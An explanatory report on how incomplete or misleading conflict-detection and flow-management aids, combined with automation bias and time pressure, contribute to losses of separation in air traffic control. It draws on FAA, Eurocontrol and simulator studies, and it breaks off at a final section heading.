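# Loss of separation from incomplete or misleading AI recommendations under time pressure in air traffic control

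## How aircraft are kept apart and where software gives advice

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft from the ground to keep them a safe distance apart. They watch aircraft on a radar display and instruct pilots, mostly by radio, to turn, climb, descend or change speed. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The required distance includes a wide margin, so most losses of separation are not collisions, but each one reduces that margin.

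Software plays a growing part in keeping aircraft apart. It predicts where they will be, warns of trouble ahead and, in some places, recommends a response. People still make nearly all the decisions, so a wrong or incomplete recommendation does harm mostly when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. Whether that person notices the error in time depends a good deal on their job and how many minutes they have left.

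### Sectors and separation minima

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. The divisions change during the day. Aerospace Innovations reported that staff at the Maastricht centre of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, open more sectors as traffic builds up, so that each controller has a smaller area to manage. This is one way to prevent sector overload, which occurs when a sector has more traffic than its controllers can handle safely.

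Inside a sector, the controller works to a separation minimum, the smallest distance allowed between two aircraft. Trainees at NATS, the main British air traffic provider, learn a minimum of 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Either distance is enough, so two airliners 2 miles apart on the map are properly separated if one flies at 35,000 feet and the other at 36,000. If the lower one drifts up by 300 feet, the pair no longer meets either minimum and has lost separation.

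The minimum separation varies with place, equipment and aircraft type. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control, and its *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets 5 miles for en route traffic below 60,000 feet and 10 miles above that. It allows 3 miles in designated areas up to 23,000 feet with good enough surveillance, and 2.5 miles between aircraft lined up on final approach if several conditions hold. A small aircraft directly behind an Airbus A380 that is flying low and slow must stay 8 miles back because of wake turbulence, and a standard formation flight adds a mile to the usual minimum. A program that applies a 5-mile minimum to every pair of aircraft will get such cases wrong.

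A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft will come too close if nobody acts. Good controllers try not to rely on a later instruction to keep aircraft apart. Carvell and colleagues describe the technique that NATS teaches as fail-safe, because each instruction should leave the aircraft separated even if no other follows. For example, a controller who stops a climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic can be distracted for five minutes without harm. If the controller instead lets the climb continue because software predicts that the aircraft will miss each other, the controller has to keep watching them.

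### The layers that protect one flight

| Layer | How far ahead | Who receives the output | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Months to minutes | Traffic manager | Traffic forecasts; proposed routes, departure times or limits |
| Conflict-detection aids | Up to about 20 minutes, 30 in some systems | Controller | Predicted conflicts |
| Short-term conflict alert | About two minutes or less | Controller | An urgent warning about a pair of aircraft |
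| TCAS, the airborne collision avoidance system | Under a minute | Pilots | A traffic warning, then an order to climb or descend |

Planners start managing air traffic well before the flights depart. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) sets out Eurocontrol's planning phases. In the strategic phase, seven or more days ahead, planners look for large mismatches between demand and capacity, such as those caused by a military exercise or a major sports event. During the last six days, they compare expected traffic with expected capacity and adjust the arrangement of sectors. *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)*, a page in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, lists rerouting whole flows of traffic among the measures for the day before. On the day itself, traffic managers react to storms, staff shortages and equipment trouble. If demand still exceeds capacity, they hold flights on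 the ground by giving each one a departure slot.

According to Pierre, the purpose of this layer is to prevent overloads and make good use of the airspace. Nobody here separates one aircraft from another, so a mistake reaches the controller indirectly, as a sector with more aircraft than planned or a stream of flights on a route that a storm has closed. By then, the traffic manager who accepted the bad forecast may be working on something else.

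Once the flight is in the air, each sector's controllers use a conflict-detection aid to plan its path through their sector. The FAA's version, which American controllers call the conflict probe, is part of ERAM, the main computer system at all 20 en route centres in the continental United States. According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, the probe uses current flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance data and radar tracks to predict each aircraft's path, then compares the paths. *Aircraft Conflict*, published by Angle of Attack, reproduces the FAA's definition of the alerts: red means two aircraft are predicted to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, and yellow means they are predicted to pass between 5 and about 12 nautical miles apart. Controllers can also enter a change they are considering to see whether it would produce an alert, which is called trial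 planning.

Some centres also have a second kind of aid, for conflicts that are closer in time. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* describes software that looks five to eight minutes ahead and, in many versions, relies more on what the aircraft is actually doing than on its flight plan. Controllers who work out a conflict in their heads add a buffer for error, but the tool's greater precision lets them use smaller turns and tighter spacing. SKYbrary warns that this leaves less room if a pilot deviates.

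If the plan fails anyway, the short-term conflict alert comes on. It mostly extends each aircraft's current radar track in a straight line, and it normally gives no remedy, so the controller has to find one. Extending the tracks further ahead would not help much, because aircraft turn and level off, and the alert would give many false warnings.

The last layer is TCAS, a cockpit system that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and computes their range and height without help from the ground. It warns the crew of traffic about 40 seconds before a possible collision. At about 25 seconds, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, and it coordinates with the other aircraft so that the two go opposite ways. Pilots must follow this instruction even if the controller has just told them to do something else. The controller often does not know about it until a pilot reports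 it. Contradictory instructions from TCAS and a controller preceded the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany.

These layers share only some weaknesses. If a controller forgets a keyboard entry, the 20-minute prediction can be wrong, but a track-based alert and TCAS are unaffected. A later layer may well catch a conflict that an earlier one missed, but with much less time to spare. By the time TCAS acts to prevent a collision, the aircraft may already have lost separation.

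### What is automated now

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work at NATS, wrote that air traffic control was still a manual task. They said that operational tools pointed out possible conflicts and predicted flight paths but did not suggest what to do.

This still describes ordinary practice at the end of 2026. It matches the FAA's instructions for the probe, under which the controller evaluates the alert and works out a solution. It is not quite true of every system, however. SKYbrary records that some local versions of the tactical tool have an advisory function, which might suggest a 10-degree right turn, for example. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* also mentions suggested headings for one or both aircraft. SKYbrary does not name the centres that use these functions, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

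A tool can influence a manoeuvre without proposing one. When a pilot asks for a different route and the trial plan shows no alerts, the FAA tells controllers to make every effort to grant the request, unless it would probably cause trouble in another sector. The absence of an alert therefore works as a recommendation to approve. SKYbrary makes a stronger claim about the tactical tool, saying that when no warnings are showing, the controller "can be assured that no potential conflicts exist at that time". This is hard to reconcile with the same page's advice against over-reliance and its caution that versions based only on surveillance data are unreliable for climbing or descending aircraft whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots.

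American controllers handling oceanic traffic have less discretion to reject the software's results. The FAA's *Section 2. Ocean21* (2014) instructs them to assume that the conflict probe's separation calculations are accurate and to override it only in listed situations, such as when applying a separation standard the probe does not support. A more recent copy of the order has the same wording. A controller who acts on a wrong result may therefore be following procedure.

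Several groups are trying to go further, including Eurocontrol, which is developing ARGOS for its Maastricht centre. Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system that would show the controller the conflict-free options, propose the best and, in some conditions such as light night traffic, carry it out on its own. In *ARGOS*, a presentation from the Maastricht centre, Hendrickx says the aim is to automate routine work so that controllers can concentrate on the hard part. Carvell and colleagues called ARGOS the closest anyone had come to automating decisions, but noted that it was not in operation and that it relied on hand-made rules of thumb rather than state-of-the-art AI. There is no sign that it has entered service since.

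Machine-learned advice for controllers is at the trial stage. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports on a simulation by JARVIS, a project within SESAR, the European air traffic research programme. Eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, spent three days separating traffic with different kinds of support. In one arrangement they had only the tactical tool, in another they also had recommendations from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and in a third the recommendations came from a method based on expert judgement. SESAR had no results to share yet. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a research prototype that instead follows explicit rules and tests each instruction in a simulation that includes uncertainty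 before issuing it.

Flow management is further along, since the FAA began using SMART, an AI-based aid for traffic managers, in September 2026.

### How advice goes wrong, and how people go wrong with it

An aid can fail its user in at least six ways. Several of the examples below are limitations documented by the FAA or SKYbrary, and the rest are invented for illustration.

- Miss: a descending aircraft slows sharply, the tool projects its old speed, and no warning appears for the traffic it will now meet.
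- False alert: the probe flags two aircraft that will pass 4 miles apart, in airspace where 3 miles is legal.
- Harmful manoeuvre: the aid recommends a left turn that takes the aircraft towards the traffic it needs to avoid.
- Omitted fact: the probe applies the standard minimum to an aircraft behind an A380 and takes no account of the extra distance required.
- Stale data: a controller stops a climb at 31,000 feet but does not enter the change, and the probe goes on modelling a climb to 37,000.
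- False certainty: a forecast puts 38 flights in a sector next hour, with no indication that a line of storms could make it 50.

The categories overlap, and stale data can cause any of the others. In the explanatory notes in *Section 1. ERAM*, the FAA warns that when the data behind a predicted path are out of date, the results "may be misleading" for neighbouring sectors as well as the one where a controller forgot the entry. The FAA also tells controllers to keep using the probe when current wind forecasts are missing or the link to an adjacent centre fails, but to bear in mind that this may affect the alerts, so controllers must judge for themselves how far to discount them.

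An incomplete recommendation contains only correct information but leaves out something the user needs, such as a third aircraft or a closed route. Checking what it contains will not expose the problem, so the user has to think of what is missing. A misleading recommendation is wrong, out of date or presented with too much certainty, and it looks just like correct output.

A controller makes an omission error by failing to act because the aid gave no warning, and a commission error by taking a wrong action because the aid recommended it. Missed conflicts can therefore lead to omission errors, and recommendations of harmful manoeuvres to commission errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines omission differently, as failing to act on an accurate signal, which would also cover a controller who ignores a correct alert. Ignoring correct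 alerts is a separate hazard, which more false alerts would probably make worse.

Automation bias and complacency are two further terms that describe why people make these errors. Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the available evidence supports. For example, a controller might see on the radar that a recommended turn looks wrong and issue it anyway. Complacency means checking an aid less often than its error rate warrants. A controller who never looks at the radar may be complacent, but nobody can check everything, and with a very reliable aid it can be sensible to look elsewhere most of the time. Merritt and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to identify complacency. Some infer it only when an error has got through, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular because it defines the behaviour partly by its result. Others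 compare how often a person checks with how often they ideally should. This avoids the circularity, but working out the ideal rate requires knowing how often the aid is wrong.

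## What calculation shows: time, error rates and traffic load

### The time left to turn an aircraft

Checking a recommendation takes time, and in an urgent conflict the speed of the aircraft limits how much is available. Two airliners flying straight towards each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots in still air, close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. They lose separation when they are 5 miles apart, so an alert two minutes earlier comes when they are 37 miles apart. Two minutes is a generous warning, since the SESAR Joint Undertaking gives it as the upper limit for ground-based alerts.

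Suppose the controller turns one aircraft by 30 degrees and leaves the other alone. Because both fly at the same speed, the turn changes the path of one relative to the other by half that angle, 15 degrees. Their minimum separation is then the distance between them at the start of the turn multiplied by the sine of 15 degrees, about 0.26. To stay 5 miles apart, they must be at least 19.3 miles apart when the turn starts. The aircraft close from 37 miles to 19.3 in about 66 seconds. In that time the controller must notice the alert, decide what to do and transmit the instruction, and the pilot must read it back and begin to turn.

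A larger turn leaves more time because it can start later. If one aircraft turns by θ degrees, it must start the turn at a distance of at least 5 ÷ sin(θ/2) miles.

| Turn by one aircraft | Latest starting distance | Time left after a two-minute alert |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 38.3 miles | None; about 5 seconds too late |
| 20 degrees | 28.8 miles | 31 seconds |
| 30 degrees | 19.3 miles | 66 seconds |
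| 45 degrees | 13.1 miles | 90 seconds |
| 60 degrees | 10.0 miles | 101 seconds |

Therefore, if a resolution aid recommended a 15-degree turn at the moment of the alert, the advice would look sensible, but the aircraft would still lose separation.

The table also overstates how much time the controller has, because it treats the turn as instantaneous. An airliner at 480 knots in a 25-degree bank changes heading by about one degree a second, so a 30-degree turn takes nearly half a minute. This has about the same effect as starting an instantaneous turn 14 seconds late, which cuts the 66 seconds to 52.

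Many real warnings give much less than two minutes' notice. Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010, *PASS Final report*) analysed 180 European incidents in which the short-term conflict alert or TCAS went off. En route, the alert came on average 26 seconds before the loss of separation, and in some cases after it. The controller gave the first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert, and the pilot responded about 10 seconds after that.

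A two-minute alert leaves enough time for those 20 seconds. In the head-on example, though, a 26-second alert comes when the aircraft are 11.9 miles apart, and they are only 6.6 miles apart when one of them starts to turn. Even if it turned 30 degrees instantly, the two would pass within 1.7 miles of each other. They would probably avoid a collision but still lose separation by a wide margin. The 26 seconds cannot be assumed to be typical of all alerts, because the sample came largely from incident reports and leaned towards serious cases.

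With a resolution aid, the controller no longer has to think of a manoeuvre but still needs time to check the one on the screen. Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues timed this check for the FAA in *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (1992). Their software displayed a single recommended manoeuvre when a short-term alert went off, and eight controllers from the Fort Worth centre judged its advice while handling heavy simulated traffic. They took 17.7 seconds on average to find a recommendation acceptable, with a range of 3 to 71 seconds. In recordings of real radio traffic, the transmission and the pilot's acknowledgement took another 10.9 seconds on average. The two together averaged 28.6 seconds, and would exceed 49 seconds in one case in twenty.

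Out of the 52 seconds in the head-on example, the average response leaves 23 to spare and the slow one leaves 3.

If the first recommendation is wrong, even the average case leaves little time to spare. Suppose the controller rejects it after 18 seconds, spends 10 more thinking of an alternative and needs 11 for the radio exchange. That takes 39 seconds and leaves 13. If the controller issues the bad instruction instead, the aircraft starts to turn after about 29 seconds. If the controller then needs 15 seconds to see that the turn is not working and 11 to transmit a correction, the total is 55 seconds, which is too late. The 10 and 15 seconds are guesses, and the geometry will have changed in the meantime. A turn that was too small will still have gained some distance, but a turn towards a third aircraft will have created another conflict.

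Controllers in the FAA trial judged 65 of the 258 recommendations they evaluated unacceptable, usually because the manoeuvre was too small or would cause a conflict with a neighbouring aircraft. The trial was deliberately demanding, with about 20 alerts an hour and each controller working alone, so controllers may respond faster in ordinary conditions. In an earlier trial, with a prototype and about half as many alerts, the average response took 13 seconds instead of 18. But controllers misread 16% of the messages in that trial, compared with 2% in the later one. Cardosi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy and partly to the clearer display in the later trial.

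The designers of such an aid have to guess how long people will take to check its advice, and allowing more time can mean that the software finds a workable manoeuvre less often. After the first trial, they raised the assumed delay from 24 seconds to 40. In the second trial, controllers reported that the software had no advice for 28% of alerts, up from 11%, although an increase in uncontrolled aircraft also contributed.

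### Why many alerts are false and silence is usually right

Alerts also compete for the controller's attention, and many of them may be false even when the aid is accurate. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict. An aid finds 95% of the conflicts and falsely flags 2% of the other pairs. On average, this gives:

| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
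| No alert | 0.5 | 970.2 | 970.7 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 29.3 alerts, or 32%, are correct. The harmless pairs outnumber the conflicts 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the conflicts do. With one conflict per 1,000 pairs instead of ten, fewer than 5% of the same aid's alerts would be correct.

Controllers who see two false alerts for every true one may well begin to discount alerts. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Detection Tool for Terminal Area* (Verma, Tang and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of the older American alert in the airspace around airports, which found that controllers responded to 56% of alerts. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that many alerts were false or unnecessary. In the European incidents, controllers did not react to about 14% of alerts. Neither figure shows how many alerts controllers were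 wrong to ignore, since some controllers may already have had the situation under control.

Better information can reduce false alerts. Verma and colleagues describe a NASA tool that used flight intentions as well as the current track. In a computer comparison using recorded traffic from Dallas/Fort Worth, it produced 2 false alerts an hour, compared with 20 for a model of the older system, and gave an average warning of 38 seconds. To keep false alerts that low, the tool needed the altitudes at which aircraft would level off. In the example above, a tenfold cut in false alerts would raise the share of correct alerts from 32% to 83%. However, controllers may have to type in the altitudes themselves, which adds work and the risk that they forget to do it.

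An air traffic provider can set the alert to ignore less serious cases. Aveneau and colleagues found that some providers want a warning of any loss of separation, while others want one only when the aircraft would come very close. The second policy interrupts controllers less often but gives them less help in keeping aircraft the legal distance apart. It also changes what counts as a false alert, so error rates from centres with different policies may not be comparable.

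The absence of an alert is far more reliable. In the table, only about one unflagged pair in 1,900 is in conflict, so a controller who assumes that an unflagged pair is safe will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But all the conflicts the aid misses are among those pairs, and a controller who has long seen unflagged pairs turn out to be safe has little reason to search for them.

### When an aid reduces missed conflicts

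Whether the aid is worth having depends on what the controller would have missed without it. Let *u* be the share of conflicts that an unaided controller misses, *m* the share that the aid misses, and *c* the catch rate, which here means the share of the aid's misses that the controller still notices in time. If the controller acts on every correct alert, the share of conflicts that get past both of them is *m*(1 − *c*). The aid reduces missed conflicts when

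*m*(1 − *c*) < *u*.

An aid that misses no more conflicts than the unaided controller does not increase missed conflicts, even if the controller catches none of its errors. Otherwise, the controller must catch more than 1 − *u*/*m* of the aid's misses for the aid to help, where *u* is the controller's unaided miss rate and *m* is the aid's. If the aid misses 5% of conflicts, the break-even catch rate is 20% for a controller who would miss 4% unaided and 60% for one who would miss 2%. An aid that would help a weaker workforce can therefore worsen the performance of a highly skilled one. Catch rates measured in experiments with deliberately faulty aids vary a good deal.

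The formula also shows how an aid can help on average while making its own failures more dangerous. Take 10,000 conflicts, an unaided miss rate of 4%, an aid that misses 5% and a catch rate of 50%. Assume also that the conflicts the aid misses are no harder for people than the rest.

| | Conflicts | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the aid shows | 9,500 | 380 | 0 |
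| Conflicts the aid misses | 500 | 20 | 250 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 250 |

The aid prevents 150 missed conflicts overall. But among the 500 conflicts it fails to show, the controller misses 250 instead of 20, because controllers search less thoroughly when they have an aid. Passengers would still be safer with the aid, although an investigator who looked only at the incidents in which it failed would correctly conclude that it had made those conflicts harder to catch. If the conflicts the software misses are also difficult for people, controllers without the aid would miss more than 20 of them, and the difference would be smaller.

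Two of the assumptions favour the aid. Controllers may dismiss some correct alerts because so many others are false. If they dismiss 2% of the correct alerts, that adds 190 missed conflicts to the 250, and the aid is worse than having none. The catch rate may also fall as the aid improves, because people check a reliable aid less. If a new version cuts the aid's own misses from 5% to 3% but the catch rate drops from 50% to 10%, the combined miss rate rises slightly, from 2.5% to 2.7%. Testing the software alone therefore cannot show whether an upgrade makes the airspace safer.

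The formula applies whether a programmer wrote the aid's rules or a machine learned them. But the miss rate has to reflect the conditions in which controllers will use the aid, and this could be harder to achieve for learned software. A system trained mostly on ordinary days might miss 2% of conflicts on such days and far more when a line of storms pushes traffic onto unusual routes, which is also when controllers have the least time to check it. For a resolution aid, the formula also needs a term for conflicts caused by following its advice.

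### From a wrong forecast to a crowded sector

A flow-management aid's mistakes reach the controller as extra traffic. Suppose a sector can handle 15 aircraft at once. At two o'clock the aid forecasts 15 for four o'clock, and the traffic manager accepts its plan. The forecast doesn't account for a route closed by a storm, and three diverted flights also enter the sector. The controller, busy with 18 aircraft, clears one of them to climb and overlooks another above it.

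The number of pairs among *n* aircraft is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so a 20% increase in aircraft, from 15 to 18, raises the number of pairs by 46%, from 105 to 153. Most pairs are far apart or at different levels and need no attention, but if the mix of traffic stays the same, the number that do need attention should also grow by roughly 46%. The forecast error of three aircraft is assumed, not measured.

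The limit of 15 is itself an estimate. In *Sector capacity model*, Hof (2014) explains the formula that the FAA used for years, which divides the average time a flight spends in the sector by 36 seconds, the average time a controller spends on each flight. Before any local adjustment, a six-minute sector gets a value of 10, and the same calculation gives 15 for a nine-minute sector. At 36 seconds each, 15 aircraft fill the controller's nine minutes, and 18 require 10.8 minutes of work.

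Welch (2008) objected that the American values counted only the work of coordinating with other sectors, and proposed a model that also included recurring tasks and conflict avoidance. Omitting conflict avoidance is serious if conflicts grow with the number of aircraft pairs, because it is then the part of the job that grows fastest. The FAA notice *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* later replaced the flight-time table with a workload-based model developed with the MITRE Corporation, and the change entered the main order in February 2019.

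The resulting number, the Monitor Alert Parameter, is a trigger for action, not a legal maximum. Under the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter* rules, staff treat it as a warning that a sector's efficiency may suffer. Traffic managers should normally look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. For a red alert, they must work out the likely effect, notify the people running the sector and recommend a response. They can also change the number to allow for storms, turbulence or a failed navigation aid.

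*A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes how the FAA's flow system predicts a sector's traffic for each minute and issues an alert for any 15-minute interval in which predicted demand exceeds the limit. The system can miss an overload if the forecast is too low or the limit is too high. For example, if turbulence means that a sector can safely take only 11 aircraft and nobody has lowered the limit from 15, an accurate forecast of 15 would not trigger an alert.

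Flights can also spend longer in a sector than expected. Suppose 100 flights enter per hour and each stays nine minutes, so an average of 15 are present at once. If they all detour around storms and stay 10.8 minutes, the average rises to 18 with no increase in entries. A tool that forecasts entries perfectly would still miss this change. Limits based on the number of flights present at once can account for it, but the FAA's *Models to determine Airspace Capacity* cautions that they need accurate and frequent updates on aircraft movements. They are therefore more vulnerable to stale data than limits based on entries.

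Keeping the number of aircraft within a sector's limit does not necessarily make the controller's job easier. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) tested several ways of rescheduling a month of traffic in the Brest region of France to relieve sectors with too many aircraft. The average daily score on a measure of traffic complexity barely changed, with results ranging from a fall of 0.04% to a rise of 0.24%. This is weak evidence that rescheduling fails to help controllers, because the measure used weights calibrated for American airspace and a daily figure can hide relief at the busiest moments. But it suggests that flow-management aids should be judged on more than whether they lower the aircraft count.

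An FAA study that compared errors with routine traffic suggests which factors matter besides the number of aircraft. For high-altitude sectors, a statistical model distinguished the two with 79% accuracy using the number of intersecting flight paths, heading changes and climbing or descending aircraft, and the average time aircraft spent under control. Eighteen aircraft in level flight along parallel routes may be easier to handle than twelve climbing through each other's paths.

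### Traffic load and loss of separation

Researchers have mostly taken it for granted that busier sectors have more losses of separation. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Complexity–Safety Correlation Models Towards Safety-Conscious Arrival Management*, Förster and Fricke (2024) reviewed 72 papers in detail and found only six models that tried to quantify the connection between safety and either traffic complexity or workload.

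One of those models, published by Murphy and colleagues in 2007, relates the number of aircraft in an American en route sector to the rate of operational errors, the FAA's term at the time for losses of separation caused by air traffic control. The rate rises with the number of aircraft to the power of 2.479. If errors were proportional to the number of aircraft pairs, the power would be about 2. Going from 15 aircraft to 18 raises the predicted rate by 57%. In *NextGen and Safety*, Murphy (2007) presented similar results to an FAA workshop as a case for automation, but the curve is also a reason to worry about automation that sends a sector too much traffic.

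Approach control shows a similar pattern after a statistical adjustment. Seelhorst and Hansen (2013), in *Impacts of Reporting Rules and Facility Consolidation on Recorded Operational Errors*, studied 1,798 errors at 16 large American approach facilities between 2004 and 2009. At first, errors seemed to rise with daily traffic to the power of only 1.31. But four of the facilities were effectively several smaller ones combined, and merging two identical facilities doubles both traffic and errors, which hides any steeper relationship within each. Adjusting for this raised the power to 2.04, so 20% more traffic would mean about 45% more errors. However, daily traffic is only a rough measure of what a controller faced at the moment of the error.

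Their results also suggest that reporting practice can change error counts far more than traffic does. Approach facilities had no universal automatic detection, so many errors were recorded only if someone reported them. Recorded errors nearly doubled, other things equal, after a 2007 rule change made minor events less burdensome to report. During a 45-day audit at the New York facility in 2005, the recorded rate was about 46 times what the model would otherwise have predicted. The en route figures are less vulnerable to this problem because American centres had automatic detection from 1984.

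Förster and Fricke also describe a European analysis in which the daily number of flights accounted for 88% of the variation in potential losses of separation. A risk-assessment tool calculated these potential losses from traffic data; they were not recorded failures by controllers. More flights almost inevitably produce more of them, so the result is weak evidence of whether busy controllers miss a larger share.

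Losses of separation also happen in quiet sectors. *An Examination of the Operational Error Database for Air Route Traffic Control* (Rodgers, 1993) includes an analysis of about 2,000 errors at American en route centres from 1985 to 1988. About 64% occurred in traffic that staff had rated as average or below average in complexity. Controllers were handling six aircraft or fewer in 31% of cases, and 12 or more in 24%. Schroeder (1982) had already found, in *The Loss of Prescribed Separation between Aircraft*, that the share of errors under heavy workload had been falling since 1965 while the share under light workload had been rising.

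These percentages are compatible with the steep curves. They count errors but don't account for how many hours controllers spent at each level of traffic, which the 1985–88 data did not record. If sectors had six aircraft or fewer 70% of the time and 12 or more 10% of the time, the hourly error rate would be more than five times as high in the busy periods, even though the quiet periods produced more errors in total.

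Light traffic may carry its own risks. Förster and Fricke mention boredom and distraction, and cite a simulator study in which safety events were more frequent at lower workload. A flow-management aid therefore does not automatically make a sector safer by sending it less traffic. Errors in busy sectors are also not necessarily worse. A second analysis in the same FAA volume, covering 1988 to 1991, found no significant association between how much separation aircraft lost and either the number of aircraft or the complexity of traffic.

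More recent European records are the closest match to the last step of the example, in which a busy controller overlooks an aircraft. Blajev (2025), in *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities*, reviewed 97 serious en route losses of separation and similar events from 2024. Sixteen reports recorded high workload, 4 underload, 3 medium workload and 2 the period just after a peak, while the other 72 gave no information about workload. The controller had cleared or instructed one aircraft and overlooked another close by in 13 of the 16 high-workload cases, compared with 37 of the remaining 81. Part of this difference may arise because investigators are more inclined to ask about workload when a controller has overlooked something than when, for example, a flight has entered restricted airspace.

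These studies measure an association between traffic and error, and Blajev's figures suggest that overlooked aircraft are part of the explanation. None of the studies examines forecasts, but it is reasonable to infer that a bad forecast that lets in extra aircraft would have the same effect, since the controller has to separate those aircraft whatever brought them there. Staff can prevent this by opening another sector or holding flights back, if they see the problem early enough.

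Heavy traffic may also make the controller's other aids less reliable. In the 1985–88 errors, mistakes in computer entries or in the paper strips that record each flight's clearances contributed to 16% of cases when the controller had unusually few aircraft for that centre and 37% when the controller had exceptionally many. Conflict-detection aids rely on those entries, so an overloaded controller may have a less accurate aid when there is least time to check it.

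## Experiments in which a conflict-detection aid fails

Whether an aid reduces missed conflicts depends partly on how many of its misses the controller catches. Researchers can learn that number only by observation, mostly in simulators, where they can make an aid fail at a chosen moment and record what its user does next.

### Experienced controllers with faulty aids

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two simulator experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulated traffic flew under Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed. As Metzger and Parasuraman describe it, pilots would also be mainly responsible for staying clear of nearby aircraft. Controllers probably find it harder to foresee conflicts under Free Flight, because they have not given the instructions that determine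 where the aircraft will go.

In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

This result concerns a particular conflict and excludes any others that the aid may have helped controllers find. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite it more broadly in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, as showing that people performed worse with an aid than without one.

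*Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2010) tested certified controllers with two kinds of imperfect aid. One missed a third of the conflicts but raised no false alerts, while the other found every conflict but a quarter of its alerts were false. Each aid therefore made one error for every three real conflicts.

In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) converted the results to a common scale for the FAA. They used Cohen's *d*, the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the spread of the scores. On this scale, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The aid that gave false alerts improved performance by 0.49. The aid that missed conflicts improved it by 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

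An aid that missed a third of all conflicts therefore did not make these controllers measurably worse overall. This is compatible with Metzger and Parasuraman's result, because the average effect can be near zero when controllers do better on the conflicts the aid finds and worse on those it misses.

### The FAA's conflict-probe simulation

American controllers saw the conflict probe's alerts only on a side screen meant for an assistant. The FAA wanted to know how reliable the probe had to be before the alerts could go on the main radar screen. For *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2016), Willems, Masalonis and colleagues recruited eight certified controllers who averaged 26 years' experience. Each worked twelve 50-minute runs.

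The researchers based the airspace on an Indianapolis sector with one of the highest rates of predicted conflicts in the country, combined with the sectors above it. Each controller worked this airspace alone. Traffic rose from about 6 aircraft to about 24, above the sector's alert limit of 19, and then fell.

Willems and colleagues planned to compare five levels of reliability, from 60% to 86%, but discovered after the experiment that a simulator fault had given the probe the same settings in every run. The study therefore cannot show how performance changes with reliability, which was its main purpose. It still recorded what eight controllers did with a probe less reliable than the one in service, and the comparison between the two screens ran as planned.

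Only one loss of separation occurred in the 96 runs. A controller cleared an airliner at 31,000 feet to descend to 24,000, through the altitudes of two other aircraft at 30,000 and 29,000. The side screen already showed muted alerts for both, and these turned red when the controller entered the clearance. The radar screen showed no warning until the short-term conflict alert went off 24 seconds later. Seven seconds after that, the controller told the pilot to hurry the descent past the first aircraft, and 8 seconds later turned the airliner away from the second. By then the airliner and the second aircraft were 4.29 miles apart horizontally and 500 feet vertically, and the controller said, "Didn't see that."

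The probe's alert was correct, but an alert on a screen that a busy controller does not look at is no more useful than a missed conflict. A test of the software alone would have counted this case as a success. Another controller said "Hell, he's clean" and sent an aircraft down towards another without noticing a red alert on the side screen. The short-term alert went off several minutes later.

Moving the alerts to the radar screen seems to have helped controllers correct such mistakes. In 22 cases, a controller took back all or part of a climb or descent because of a conflict. The correction came after an average of 26 seconds when the radar screen showed an alert for that aircraft, and after 63 seconds when it did not. The difference probably exaggerates the benefit. Three of the twelve cases without an alert came from runs in which the radar screen displayed other alerts. These three may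 have had no alert because the conflicts were milder or further off, which would also have given the controller less reason to hurry.

Controllers also used the radar-screen alerts to test an instruction before issuing it. In 12 cases they typed in an altitude, saw an alert appear and issued a different instruction or none, usually within a few seconds. One controller considered moving an aircraft to 34,000 feet, found that this would create a new conflict and turned it 10 degrees right instead.

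This habit is risky when the probe is wrong. One controller turned an aircraft to avoid restricted airspace and put it in the path of another. The probe showed no alert, and the controller noticed the conflict only when the short-term alert went off: "No alert on those two; I completely forgot about it." This is a single anecdote, but it describes a clear omission error by a highly experienced controller.

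Putting alerts on the radar screen had smaller drawbacks too. Controllers handed 83% of departing flights over to the next radio frequency correctly and on time when the alerts were only on the side screen, and 79% when they were on both screens. Expert observers rated controllers' awareness of the traffic lower when the radar screen showed alerts from an improved version of the probe, and thought controllers were reacting to the alerts more and searching for conflicts less. These effects were small, and the experiment had only one loss of separation, which is too few to tell whether they would make one more likely.

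### Students taking over from automation

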